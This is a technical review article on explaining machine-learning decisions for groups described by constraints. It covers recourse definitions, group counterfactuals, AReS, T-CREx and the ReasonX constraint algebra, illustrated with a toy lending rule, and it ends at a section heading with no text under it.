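# Explaining a model's decisions for a sub-population described by constraints

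## What it means to describe an input by constraints

Explainable AI tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, especially those too large or opaque for a person to read directly. Most of its methods explain one prediction at a time. They start from an input in which every feature (a column of a table, such as age, income or years in a job) has a value, and they show why the model gave its output or what change to the input would have produced a different one. A smaller body of work starts from a description that does not fix every value, such as "age at least 20, income unknown". The explanation then concerns everyone who fits the description, a group that may be infinitely large.

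*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) introduces the idea with a cup of water. The cup stands in a room at temperature T1, a heater adds T2 (both in Celsius), and a small decision tree classes the water as liquid when 0 < T1 + T2 < 100 and as not liquid otherwise. If T1 = −10 and T2 = 20, the sum is 10, so the tree predicts "liquid", and the explanation is the condition 0 < T1 + T2 < 100. If we know only that T1 = −10, the condition becomes 10 < T2 < 110, so the tree predicts "liquid" for any heater contribution in that range and "not liquid" otherwise. (The paper's introduction prints 100 for the upper limit in one place, but the tree gives 110.) This answer doesn't require guessing T2, and it gives more information than a guess would because it includes the two values of T2 at which the prediction changes.

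A *fully specified instance* is an input in which every feature has a single value; geometrically, it is a point. An *under-specified instance* is an input described by constraints that leave at least one feature open, either entirely or within bounds. Its *completions* are the fully specified instances that satisfy those constraints. For example, (T1 = −10, T2 = 20) and (T1 = −10, T2 = 500) are both completions of "T1 = −10". The set of all completions is the *sub-population*. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) uses "completions" in the same sense, but all its features are binary, and it marks the open features of a partial instance with a blank symbol.

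A feature may be left open because its value is missing or because the question concerns a whole group. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) mentions medical tests that are slow, expensive or invasive, and people who would rather not disclose their family's income. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats applicants over 60 leaves the other features open on purpose, even though no values are missing.

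An *extensional* description of a group lists its members as data points, such as the applicants in a file, while an *intensional* description gives the condition that members satisfy. State and colleagues make this distinction between their system, ReasonX, which describes groups by conditions, and earlier work on explaining groups, which treats a sub-population as a set of points. A list includes only recorded people, in the proportions in which they were recorded, so a finding about it may not hold for the next applicant. A condition also covers people who have never applied, but it includes impossible people too, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, unless further constraints rule them out. It also doesn't specify how common each kind of member is.

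The intensional approach is older than explainable AI. It comes from constraint logic programming, which Jaffar and Lassez (1987), in *Constraint Logic Programming*, described as a family of languages that reason directly with equations and inequalities. In one of their examples, a heat problem with an unknown boundary temperature B, the program's answer is the formula X = 50 + 0.25B. Jaffar and Maher (1994), in their survey *Constraint Logic Programming*, note that constraints specify both the query and the answers. Kanellakis, Kuper and Revesz (1992), in *Constraint Query Languages*, applied the idea to databases, so that an entry could be a finite formula representing infinitely many points. Van den Bussche (2016), in the tutorial *Constraint databases*, traces that step to Kanellakis's 1988 visit to Lassez's group at IBM.

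Kanellakis and colleagues also noticed that a constraint can mean two different things. In their databases, it describes a set of points that are all in the database, just as a rectangle on a map includes every point inside it. Other users of constraints, such as people who model concurrent computer processes, mean that exactly one of the points is the true state and that nobody yet knows which. Similarly, "age at least 20, income unknown" can describe a group of many people or one person about whom the lender knows little. The completions and the algebra are the same in both cases, but the result should be read differently.

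### Decision trees, factual rules and recourse

A *decision tree* classifies an input by testing its features. Each internal node tests a condition, each outcome leads to another node, and each path ends in a leaf that assigns a class. Trees suit reasoning by constraints because a path from root to leaf is a conjunction of conditions. Where those conditions are linear, as in the cup example, the path is a *linear constraint*, which is a conjunction of linear equalities and inequalities. Its solutions form a flat-sided region called a polyhedron.

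The running example is a decision tree with a single test. A lender looks at two features of an applicant, x1 and x2, refuses the applicant when x1 + x2 < 5, and approves otherwise. State and colleagues use the same inequality without giving it a real-world interpretation.

Take an applicant with x1 = 2 and x2 = 2. The total is 4 and the lender refuses. The *factual rule* for this decision consists of the conditions on the path that leads to it: if x1 + x2 < 5, then refuse. It applies to a good many people besides this applicant, since a path is already a region. (Another kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, looks instead for a minimal set of the applicant's own feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are.)

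A *contrastive example* is a point that receives a different prediction and satisfies any limits on the change. If x1 must stay at 2, then x2 = 3 and x2 = 7 both give contrastive examples for this applicant. All such points form a *contrastive region*, here x1 = 2 and x2 ≥ 3. The point in this region nearest to the applicant is x2 = 3, one unit away.

*Recourse* is a narrower notion. It means a change that a person can actually make and that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. A different birthplace might flip a model's prediction, and as a contrastive example it would reveal something important about the model, but applicants can't change where they were born. Any claim about recourse therefore depends on which changes are permitted. State and colleagues write these limits as constraints between a person's current features and their possible future ones. For example, birthplace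 stays the same, age can only increase, and an amount in euros changes only if the same amount in dollars does. Somebody has to supply these limits, and a mistake in them leads to a mistake in the conclusion about recourse.

### Three ways to leave a feature open

The loosest description puts no constraint on the unspecified features. If x1 = 2 and x2 is unspecified, the completions form a line, unlimited in both directions. Béjar and colleagues represent this case by giving each feature an extra value that means "unspecified". A partial input then covers a full point if the two agree on every feature that has an ordinary value in the partial input. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* uses a blank symbol for the same purpose.

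A bound such as age ≥ 20 rules out part of a feature's range, whereas age = 20 fixes the feature and leaving age out allows any value. For the lender, x1 = 2 with 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2 describes a short segment on which every applicant has a total of at most 4. The lender refuses them all, even though x2 is not fixed. A marker that means only "unspecified" cannot express this bound, because with it x2 is either known exactly or not known at all.

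The third way to describe an input is to state a relation between its features. Kanellakis and colleagues give x + y = 2.5 as a single database entry. It fixes neither x nor y, but a value for either one determines the other. In the currency example, if the euro figure is always 1.16 times the dollar figure, both can be unknown, but only one can vary independently.

A relation between features can determine a decision when no fact about a single feature would. Suppose the lender learns that x1 + x2 = 4 for an applicant. Either feature could still have any value, but every pair of values that satisfies the equation leads to a refusal. Separate bounds on x1 and x2 could not reproduce this, because ranges that contain the whole line x1 + x2 = 4 must include every value of both features, and so they also cover many people whom the lender would approve.

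### When completions get different predictions

A model may make different predictions for different points in a region, so an explanation method needs a policy for handling them. The quickest policy is to reduce the region to a single point by filling in the open feature with a typical value. If x2 is usually 5, then "x1 = 2, x2 unknown" becomes (2, 5). The lender approves, and the explanation is about an applicant who may not exist. Three other policies keep the region.

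One option is to split the description by combining it with the conditions on each path of the tree and discarding the combinations that no point satisfies. This divides the sub-population into pieces, each with a single prediction and a single factual rule. For x1 = 2 in the tree above, State and colleagues get two pieces, x2 < 3 (refuse) and x2 ≥ 3 (approve). Splitting loses nothing, but a loose description can cover most of the leaves of a large tree, and a list of several hundred pieces is a poor explanation.

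Another policy is to return the set of predictions that occur. Béjar and colleagues define the prediction for a partial input as the set of classes that the model assigns to at least one completion. In symbols, with κ for the model and v ⊑ z for "v is a completion of z":

κ′(z) = { c : there is a v with v ⊑ z and κ(v) = c }

For x1 = 2 this gives {refuse, approve}, which rules out neither class. Béjar and colleagues set aside the case where the set contains every class, so with only two classes the set is informative exactly when it has one element, as it does for x1 = 2 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2. With more classes, a set can have several elements and still be informative. In a medical tree that they borrow, with four grades running from "dengue fever probable" to "non-dengue fever probable", a patient with two of six measurements missing still falls within the two grades on the dengue side.

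The remaining policy is to average over the open features by putting a probability distribution on them and reporting the share of completions that get each prediction. If x1 = 2 and x2 is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the lender approves 70% of the sub-population. If x2 is spread evenly between 0 and 4, the lender approves 25%. The rule and the value of x1 are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the distribution, which the constraints do not specify. If x2 has no bounds, no evenly spread distribution exists. An average also hides who is approved and who is refused, which is usually what a refused applicant wants to know.

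### Four things that "the group has recourse" can mean

Recourse raises a further difficulty because a claim about a group's recourse involves choosing both a member and a change, and the order of those choices matters. Let f(x) = 1 when the lender approves x and 0 when it refuses. Let S be the refused part of a sub-population, and let A(x) be the set of changes that member x can make, so that x + a is the same person after change a. A member x of S has recourse if f(x + a) = 1 for some a in A(x). The sentence "this group has recourse" could then mean that some member has it, that every member has it, possibly through different changes, or that one change works for all of them. The sentence "this group has no recourse" usually means that no member has it.

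The right-hand column of the table gives an example of each. Every example uses the group with x1 = 2 and 0 ≤ x2 < 3, and x1 cannot be changed. Only the limits on x2 vary.

| Reading | Formula | Example: what members can do about x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Some member | ∃x ∈ S ∃a ∈ A(x): f(x + a) = 1 | raise it by at most 2 |
| Every member | ∀x ∈ S ∃a ∈ A(x): f(x + a) = 1 | raise it by any amount, but not beyond 4 |
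| One change for all | ∃a ∀x ∈ S: a ∈ A(x) and f(x + a) = 1 | raise it by any amount |
| No member | ∀x ∈ S ∀a ∈ A(x): f(x + a) = 0 | nothing |

When members can add at most 2, an applicant with x2 = 1.5 can reach 3.5 and get the loan, but one with x2 = 0.5 can reach only 2.5, for a total of 4.5, and is still refused. So only some members have recourse. If the limit is instead a ceiling of 4 on x2 itself (as with a rating from 0 to 4), every member can reach 3, but no single increase works for all of them, because the applicant at 0 needs to add at least 3 and the applicant at 2.5 has room for only 1.5. With neither limit, adding 3 works for every member.

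If one change works for every member of S, then every member has recourse, and if every member has recourse, then at least one does, provided S is not empty. The table shows that neither converse holds. Whether one change works for everyone also depends on how a change is defined. Under the ceiling of 4, no single increase works for the whole group, but raising x2 to 3 does, because each member can increase x2 by a different amount. Two methods may give different answers about whether a group has a common remedy only because they measure change differently.

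The no-member reading is the exact negation of the some-member reading. Start from the denial that some member has recourse and move the "not" inwards:

not [∃x ∈ S ∃a ∈ A(x): f(x + a) = 1]

⇔ ∀x ∈ S not [∃a ∈ A(x): f(x + a) = 1]

⇔ ∀x ∈ S ∀a ∈ A(x): f(x + a) ≠ 1

⇔ ∀x ∈ S ∀a ∈ A(x): f(x + a) = 0

The last step uses the fact that the lender has only two possible decisions. It follows that a single member with one successful, feasible change refutes the claim that a group has no recourse. The negation of "every member has recourse" is "at least one member has none", which is far weaker than "no member has any". If the constraints contradict one another, as in age ≥ 20 and age ≤ 18, the group is empty, and "every member has recourse" and "no member has recourse" are both true. A method should therefore check that the description has at least one completion before it reports either.

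The some-member reading is easy to satisfy. The group in the table extends to the lender's boundary at x2 = 3, so if members can raise x2 at all, someone close enough to the boundary has recourse. A search for the shortest change that starts anywhere in the group will find that person, but this doesn't show whether the applicant at x2 = 0 has recourse.

The readings mean something different when the constraints describe one partly known person instead of a group. "Some member has recourse" then means that this applicant might have recourse, given what the lender knows. "Every member has recourse" means that the applicant has recourse whatever the value of x2, though an adviser who doesn't know x2 may be unable to say what the applicant should do. To give advice without asking for x2, the adviser needs one change that works for every possible value of it.

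## Groups given as lists of data points: recourse summaries and group counterfactuals

A lender that wants to know what its refused applicants could do differently usually starts from its own files. Suppose the files list three refused applicants, all with x1 = 2, whose x2 values are 0.5, 1 and 2.5. Approval requires x1 + x2 to reach 5, so the applicants need to raise x2 by 2.5, 2 and 0.5 respectively. Raising x2 by 2.5 would get all three approved, although the second and third applicants need less.

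Then a fourth person applies, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 0.2. This applicant needs to raise x2 by 2.8, to 3. Following the common advice raises it only to 2.7, so the lender still refuses.

| x2 now | Rise needed | x2 after a common rise of 2.5 | x2 after a common target of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 (approved) | 3 (approved) |
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 (approved) | 3 (approved) |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 (approved) | 3 (approved) |
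| 0.2 (not on file) | 2.8 | 2.7 (refused) | 3 (approved) |

The advice was correct for the three people on file, but the next applicant may always need more than anyone before them. If all four come from the same source, each is equally likely to need the most, so the chance that the newcomer does is one in four, ignoring ties. With 99 people on file, it is one in 100. With a description by constraints, the lender can say that a rise of 3 is enough for everyone with x1 = 2 and 0 ≤ x2 < 3, including future applicants. To know this, the lender has to reason from the decision rule itself, as ReasonX does for decision trees.

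The common target in the last column works for all four applicants only because they share x1 = 2. Someone with x1 = 1 who raises x2 to 3 has a total of only 4, so it matters exactly what the members of a group share. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, distinguish between methods that give the group one point to move to, one vector to add to everyone's features, or one direction in which people move by different amounts. The name "group counterfactual" comes from the use of "counterfactual" for a contrastive example in most of this literature.

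### Assigning contrastive examples to people

Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024), in *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the choice of contrastive examples as an optimisation problem. The inputs are a list of people, a classifier that gives each point a probability of belonging to the good class, and a cost for moving from one point to another. Low cost and high probability pull against each other, since the cheapest points to reach tend to lie just past the boundary. One way to settle this is to fix a minimum probability ν and look for the cheapest examples that meet it:

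minimise C(x⁰, x) subject to P(x) ≥ ν

Here x⁰ is the list of people and x is the list of contrastive examples, so C and P summarise costs and probabilities over the group.

The output depends on how the modeller allocates examples to people. Each person may get their own example, or several to choose from. Everyone may share one, which then serves as a benchmark for the group. Or the method may divide the list into subgroups and find one example for each, choosing the division and the examples together. Carrizosa and colleagues compare this to deciding where to build facilities, with the people as customers. They mainly contribute this catalogue of models and its open problems. *One-for-many Counterfactual Explanations by Column Generation* (Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe, 2024) takes up the version with subgroups. It looks for the smallest number of explanations that covers everyone on the list,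 and limits how many features each explanation may change.

Giving each person their own example may add nothing to explaining people one at a time. For a linear classifier, as Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations*, point out, the problem splits into a separate one for each person. To learn something about the group, the modeller has to link the examples, for instance by requiring that people who start close together also end close together. With xᵢ′ for the example given to person i, and K for a constant that the modeller chooses, the condition is

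‖xᵢ′ − xⱼ′‖ ≤ K ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for every pair i, j

This still allows everyone to end up at the same point. If x1 cannot change, the approved point that requires the least change for all three of the lender's applicants is (2, 3), and the method sends them all there. That does no harm with loans, but Valero-Leal and colleagues describe a housing market in which such a method directs every buyer to the same affordable house.

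To fix this, they add a lower limit on the distances so that the group cannot collapse, and they fit a function g(x) = Ax + b instead of a separate point for each person. With d features, the function has d² + d parameters regardless of the length of the list, and it can be applied to a new person without another optimisation. If the distances between people must stay exactly the same, the function that changes the three applicants least is "add 2.5 to x2".

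That advice failed the applicant at 0.2. The optimisation requires the function to work only for the people on the list, so testing is needed to find out how well it works for anyone else. Valero-Leal and colleagues tested this with logistic regression models on 15 datasets, using clustering to form 300 groups. They report that the functions generalise accurately at negligible extra cost.

### Do shared explanations help people understand a model?

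In focus groups about a system that predicts mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, dairy farmers said they would often see several similar cows flagged at once. They expected a shared explanation to tell them more about illness in the herd than a separate one for each cow. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, built a method for this situation and tested it on 207 people. The conference version is Warren, Delaney and colleagues (2024), *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually*.

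The method starts from one fully specified instance and its four nearest neighbours with the same prediction. It finds a contrastive example for each and notes which features those examples change most often. It then takes values for these features from real data points in the other class, substitutes the same values into all five instances, and keeps the values that change the most predictions as a shared target. In the paper's illustration, Tom works 43 hours a week, Mary 40 and Joe 22, and the model would have put each of them above $50,000 a year if they had worked 50. The explanations look alike, but Tom would have to add 7 hours, Mary 10 and Joe 28, four times as many as Tom.

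Warren and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Participants guessed the model's prediction for 40 people, and after each guess they saw the correct answer with an explanation. They then guessed for 40 new people without help. One condition (68 participants) gave every person in the training phase a separate explanation. Another (70 participants) used shared targets, and a third (69 participants) added a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

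| Average | Separate explanations | Shared target | Shared target with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses in the test phase | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (summed score) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust in the system (summed score) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

Participants improved between the phases, from 79.5% to 82.9% correct (p < .001), but the kind of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .840) or on the improvement (p = .203). The paper bases its claim of "modest but definite improvements" from group counterfactuals on Page's test, which tests for a rise in a predicted order (separate explanations, then shared targets, then shared targets with a hint). The test found such a trend for accuracy (p = .013) and for the three ratings. However, average accuracy is slightly lower with the hint than without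 it, and average confidence and satisfaction are lower with shared targets alone than with separate explanations.

Satisfaction shows the clearest difference, though the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for confidence, which looks like a copying error. The reported averages and standard deviations imply F ≈ 2.9 and p ≈ .06, just short of the usual significance threshold. Warren and colleagues plausibly suggest that the high starting accuracy left little room for improvement. The study gives weak evidence that shared targets help people predict a model's decisions, and it did not test whether they help anyone obtain recourse.

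### AReS: a rule set that summarises recourse

A manager deciding whether to deploy a model needs an overview of the recourse it offers, which is hard to get from many individual explanations. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, designed AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries) to provide this overview. It takes a dataset, the model's decisions on it, a cost for changing each feature, and a set of candidate conditions such as "age ≥ 50", which an algorithm for finding frequent combinations can supply.

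Experts would struggle to put a number on the difficulty of raising one's income, so AReS can derive the costs from pairwise comparisons. If pᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which experts judge feature i harder to change than feature j, the method looks for costs β that fit

pᵢⱼ = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

The output is a set of two-level rules, where the outer level describes a subgroup and the inner level gives the recourse. For the lender, a rule might be "among applicants with x1 = 2, if x2 ≤ 1, change x2 to 3." A user can restrict the outer level to features of interest, such as race or foreign-worker status, and compare the recourse across subgroups.

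AReS chooses the rules by weighing four quantities. It rewards coverage, the number of refused people in the dataset who match at least one rule. It penalises incorrect recourse, which it counts by applying each rule's change to every refused person who matches the rule and rerunning the model. It also penalises altering features that are hard to change and altering features by large amounts. To keep the summary readable, AReS limits the number of rules, subgroups and conditions per rule (to at most 20, 10 and 7 in the experiments).

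Finding the best rule set is computationally intractable in general, so AReS uses a local search that is guaranteed to score at least ρ times the best possible score, where ρ = 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ), k is the number of limits and δ is a small positive number. Rawal and Lakkaraju prove that, if the model leaves every refused person some recourse, AReS gives incorrect recourse to at most a fraction 1 − ρ of them. With three limits, ρ is just under 3/16, so AReS could give incorrect recourse to about 81% of refused people and still satisfy the theorem. Because this bound is so weak, the case for AReS has to rest on its measured performance.

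Rawal and Lakkaraju compared AReS with methods that find recourse for individuals, using three kinds of model on each of three datasets (credit, bail and reoffending). In all nine combinations, AReS recommended the easiest changes on average, and its accuracy was the highest or within half a percentage point of the highest. For a neural network on the reoffending data, 99.37% of the refused people would have obtained the better prediction by following the rules. For a random forest on the credit data, the figure was only 39.87%, although none of the competing methods did better.

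Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated the experts' comparisons with random numbers, so recourse that counted as easy in the experiment may not be easy for a real person. They also used the same half of each dataset to construct the rules and to evaluate them. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the summary fits people on the list, and the applicant at x2 = 0.2 would not have been on it.

Rawal and Lakkaraju also tested whether the summaries help people notice discrimination. They built a model that required one racial group to change twice as many features, and showed 21 participants either the AReS rules or averages of individual recourses. Of those shown the AReS rules, 90% noticed the bias and 70% described it correctly, compared with 20% and none of those shown averages. However, the biased model was a two-level rule set, the same form AReS produces. In a follow-up with 36 more people,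 88.9% of those shown AReS rules noticed the bias in a neural network, compared with 44.4% of those shown averages, but for a logistic regression model the figure was 88.9% in both groups. The follow-up percentages fit groups of nine people, which are large enough to show a big difference in favour of the summaries but too small to estimate its size.

### T-CREx: recourse rules from surrogate trees

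T-CREx, the method of Bewley and colleagues, also produces rules, but it learns their thresholds from a surrogate tree, a decision tree trained to imitate the original model. (It can use several trees, but one usually worked well.) Its inputs are a sample of realistic data points, the model's output for each, and the output that people want. Each node of the tree corresponds to a box, a range of values for every feature. T-CREx evaluates a box R by two numbers:

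feasibility(R) = the probability that a realistic input lies in R

accuracy(R) = the probability that the model gives the desired output to a realistic input in R

It keeps each box that meets both minimums, unless that box lies inside a larger one that also meets them. For each person, it then picks the box that requires the fewest feature changes, choosing the more feasible box if there is a tie. A second tree divides all possible inputs into regions whose members get the same box. Bewley and colleagues call the descriptions of these regions metarules.

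For an unmarried 45-year-old in the census data who has no degree and works 35 hours a week, for instance, the rule is that the model would very probably predict a high income if the person were married and had at least a bachelor's degree, provided that their age stayed between 40 and 51 and their hours at 40 or below. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours. The rule includes ranges that some features must stay within as well as the changes required, and recourse can fail if a person overlooks those ranges.

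Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx on nine datasets with AReS and two methods that find rules for individuals, testing the rules on held-out data. T-CREx gave the most accurate rules on eight datasets when the minimum accuracy was set to 99%, and the rules with the highest feasibility on all nine when it was set to 90%. It was also far faster. It explained every test input on every dataset in less than five seconds in total, about a thirteenth of the average time AReS needed for a single input on one of the credit datasets.

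AReS and T-CREx are therefore mixed cases. Their output is intensional, because a rule applies to anyone who meets its conditions. But a rule's figures come from counting data points, and T-CREx can accept a box even if the model refuses some people in it.

The lender example shows why this matters for recourse. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over values of x1 and x2 from 0 to 10. The box x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≥ 2 contains 64% of them, and the lender refuses only those in a small triangle at its lower corner. The triangle has an area of 0.5 out of 64, so the box is 99.2% accurate. An applicant with x1 = 2 and x2 = 0.5 reads the rule and raises x2 to 2, but the total is then only 4 and the lender still refuses. All the refusals lie in the corner where someone who makes the smallest possible change will arrive. The 99.2% is an average over people spread across the box, so it does not give this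 applicant's chance of success.

T-CREx also has no way to exclude changes that people cannot make. On a diabetes dataset, one of its rules for a "no diabetes" prediction was a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30.5. This was the best rule for twelve test cases, seven of them people over 30. Six of those seven already had a low enough glucose level, so they could satisfy the rule only by being younger. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect that a later version could include such limits. Until then, the rules may show how a model treats age, but they cannot serve as recourse unless someone checks that people can make the changes.

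### When the group is a set of images

For tabular data, an analyst can define a group by listing its members or by stating a condition. Stating a condition is much harder for images, because their features are pixels. For example, no short list of bounds on pixel values describes all the photographs that a model correctly classifies as ships, since a ship can have any colour and appear almost anywhere in the frame. In practice, the analyst collects images and keeps those on which the model behaves in the specified way.

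*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains behaviour over such collections in terms of concepts like "harbour" and "forest". The method represents each concept as a direction in the model's internal representation of an image. It finds these directions using CLIP, a model trained to give images and their captions similar representations. It can erase a concept by editing an image's internal representation until the concept's strength is zero.

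For each image, the method looks for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all other concepts are erased. These are sufficient reasons made of concepts instead of feature values. It also looks for minimal sets whose erasure changes the prediction. The explanation for the group is a histogram of how often each set occurs across the collection. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some ship images, and "forest" alone for some deer images, which suggests that the model relies on the background.

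In tests on three image classifiers and two datasets, Canizales and colleagues found that a few short explanations accounted for a large majority of the images. They also report that the explanations apply to unseen images on which the model behaves the same way. The histogram of explanations shows how common each one is, but it doesn't rule out an image that needs a different one. Even for a single image, the guarantee depends on how well the erasure works, and erasing one concept can alter others. Checking every combination of concepts would also take too long, so the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. Their experiments support this assumption but don't prove that it holds for the models.

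### Where data points have the advantage

Unlike a condition, a list of people shows how they are distributed. If 200 of 300 refused applicants need a rise of less than 1, the lender knows that most of them are close to approval, whereas the condition 0 ≤ x2 < 3 would also hold if everyone were near 0. Counts from a file describe the people who actually apply, as long as the same kinds of people keep applying. They are least reliable for small subgroups. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that errors in an AReS summary may hide a model's bias, especially against groups with few members in the data.

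Using real data points also excludes impossible people, barring errors in the file, without anyone having to specify what is impossible. Carrizosa and colleagues allow the contrastive examples to come from the data, so that each one is a real case. This advantage disappears when a method edits the points. Warren and colleagues take their target values from real people, but they put one person's hours and education into another person's record, which may create a combination that nobody has.

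AReS and T-CREx don't need access to a model's internals, only its outputs for the inputs they submit. An outside auditor can therefore use them on a neural network too complex to write as a manageable set of linear constraints. A method that analyzes a decision tree can be applied to such a network only through a surrogate, so its conclusions are about the surrogate. T-CREx also builds a surrogate, but it measures the accuracy of each box against the original model's outputs.

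A single applicant on a list can also disprove the claim that no member of a wider group has recourse, or the claim that every member does. But the list alone cannot prove either claim when the group includes people who are not on it. An audit that checks 10,000 applicants and finds recourse for each can still miss a small region between them where a new applicant would have none.

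## ReasonX: queries over linear constraints

ReasonX solves for whole regions of a decision tree's inputs, so it leaves no gaps between data points. It expresses the tree, the description of the applicants and the limits on what they can change as linear inequalities, and solves them together.

*Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) introduced ReasonX through an invented conversation about a loan, although the real tool takes Python commands and cannot hold a conversation. In the example, a refused applicant aged 35 asks for options and is given two, one of which is to be ten years older. The applicant then asks about anyone with the same characteristics who wants at least €10,000 and is 35 or younger, and learns that the lender always rejects such people. A companion paper, *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (State, Ruggieri and Turini,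 2023), described the program that does the reasoning. State's doctoral thesis, *Explainability requirements and a declarative explanation tool*, followed in 2024. The 2026 paper by State and colleagues formally defined every operation and added the measurements that State, Ruggieri and Turini had acknowledged were missing from the first paper.

### Theories and operators

ReasonX gives each feature a separate variable for every instance in a query. F.x2 is an applicant's current value of x2, and CE.x2 is the value in the contrastive instance, the version of the applicant that gets the other decision. Constraints can connect these variables. For example, CE.x1 = F.x1 means that x1 cannot change, and CE.age ≥ F.age means that age cannot decrease.

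A *theory* is a set of linear constraints, read as a disjunction. A point satisfies the theory if it satisfies at least one constraint in the set, and it satisfies a constraint only if all the inequalities in it hold. A tree's predictions of one class fit this form, with one constraint for each path that leads to that class. The lender's refusals need only one constraint, x1 + x2 < 5. If the lender also refused everyone with x1 above 9, the refusals would form a theory with two:

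{ x1 + x2 < 5,  (x1 + x2 ≥ 5 ∧ x1 > 9) }

Seven operators build theories.

| Operator | Resulting theory |
|---|---|
| inst(I, DT, l, pr) | One constraint for each path of tree DT that predicts class l with confidence at least pr, written in the variables of instance I |
| {U} | A single constraint containing the user's own conditions |
| cross(E₁, …, Eₖ) | Every conjunction that takes one constraint from each of the theories |
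| sat(E) | The constraints in E that have at least one solution |
| π_w(E) | Each constraint in E, rewritten to mention only the features in w |
| inf(E, f) | Each constraint in E, plus the condition that the linear function f equals its infimum, the greatest lower bound on its values under that constraint |
| relax(E) | Each constraint in E, with a < b replaced by a ≤ b − ε and a > b by a ≥ b + ε, for a small ε |

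The confidence of a path is the tree's estimate of how often the path's prediction is correct or, for a surrogate tree, how often it matches the original model's prediction.

A typical query uses *inst* twice, once for the applicant and once for the contrastive instance. If two paths lead to refusal and three to approval, *cross* produces six conjunctions, and *sat* discards the unsatisfiable ones. The projection π then removes variables that the user doesn't need. It keeps a combination of values for the remaining features if at least one combination of values for the removed features satisfies the constraints with it.

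Every operator takes theories (or the tree and the user's conditions) and produces a theory. State and colleagues therefore call the algebra *closed*, and compare it to the algebra behind relational databases, in which a query on tables produces another table. Closure saves the user effort by letting them use part of one answer in the next query. For example, an analyst can find the changes that satisfy this year's model, then search only those for changes that also satisfy next year's model. The current implementation still recomputes each revised query from scratch, so closure doesn't reduce computation.

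The algebra handles real numbers, so ReasonX has to translate other features into numbers. An ordinal feature, such as level of education, becomes an integer between two bounds. A nominal feature, such as type of employer, becomes a group of variables that each equal 0 or 1 and add up to 1. A Python layer makes these translations and passes the query to an interpreter written in Prolog, a logic programming language.

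### The lender's applicants as a query

Suppose the lender knows only that x1 = 2. The query for the refused part of this group combines the refusing path with the one known value (leaving out the confidence threshold, since the example tree makes no errors):

sat(cross(inst(F, DT, refuse), {F.x1 = 2}))  =  { F.x1 = 2 ∧ F.x2 < 3 }

For the contrastive region, the user adds a second instance that the lender approves and requires x1 to stay the same:

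E = sat(cross(inst(F, DT, refuse), inst(CE, DT, approve), {F.x1 = 2, CE.x1 = F.x1}))

   = { F.x1 = 2 ∧ F.x2 < 3 ∧ CE.x1 = 2 ∧ CE.x2 ≥ 3 }

Projecting E onto the contrastive instance leaves CE.x1 = 2 and CE.x2 ≥ 3. An applicant known to have x1 = 2 and x2 = 2 gets the same region. The region shows which values members of the group would need to reach, but not how much any member's values would have to change.

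The next step is to find the smallest change. ReasonX can measure distance as the sum of the changes in all features, which here is CE.x2 − F.x2. An applicant at 2.9 is 0.1 away from approval, and an applicant at 2.99 is 0.01 away. The distance can be arbitrarily small but never zero, because the lender approves applicants at exactly 3, so no pair of points attains the infimum of 0. When *inf* adds the condition that the distance equals 0, it forces F.x2 = CE.x2. This contradicts F.x2 < 3 ≤ CE.x2, so the theory has no solution.

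The *relax* operator repairs this by changing F.x2 < 3 to F.x2 ≤ 3 − ε, so that a minimum exists. The applicant is at 3 − ε and the target is at 3, a distance of ε. (State and colleagues print these two values the other way round, which would put the applicant on the approved side and the target on the refused one.) Despite its name, the operator makes the constraint slightly stricter, removing a strip of width ε from the solutions.

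Without this step, a contrastive example can fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. This happened in an early demonstration by State and colleagues on Adult Income, a set of census data for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Reason to explain*, the nearest contrastive example printed for a 19-year-old had a capital gain of 5119.0, but the rule for the higher income class required a gain above 5119.0. The 2026 version of the demonstration gives 5119.01.

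### The best-placed member and the worst-placed member

When F describes a group, the minimisation chooses the applicant as well as the target. With S for the refused part of the group, T(x) for the approved points that member x may move to, and d for distance, ReasonX computes the first of these quantities, whereas a lender who wants to know what its applicants face may need the second:

best-placed member: the smallest value over x in S of [the smallest d(x, y) over y in T(x)]

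worst-placed member: the largest value over x in S of [the smallest d(x, y) over y in T(x)]

If the group is restricted to 0 ≤ x2 < 3, a member at x2 needs an increase of 3 − x2, which ranges from just above 0 to 3. ReasonX returns ε, the increase needed by someone just below the boundary, while the applicant at x2 = 0 needs 3. If ε is 0.01 and the lender tells the whole group that a rise of 0.01 is enough, the advice fails for almost everyone.

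The algebra has no operator for the second quantity. In this example the user can get it with two queries. The first finds that approval starts at 3, and the second minimises F.x2 over the refused part, which gives 0. This works because everyone in the group has the same nearest target. When the nearest target varies between members, two such queries are not enough.

### Finding out who has recourse

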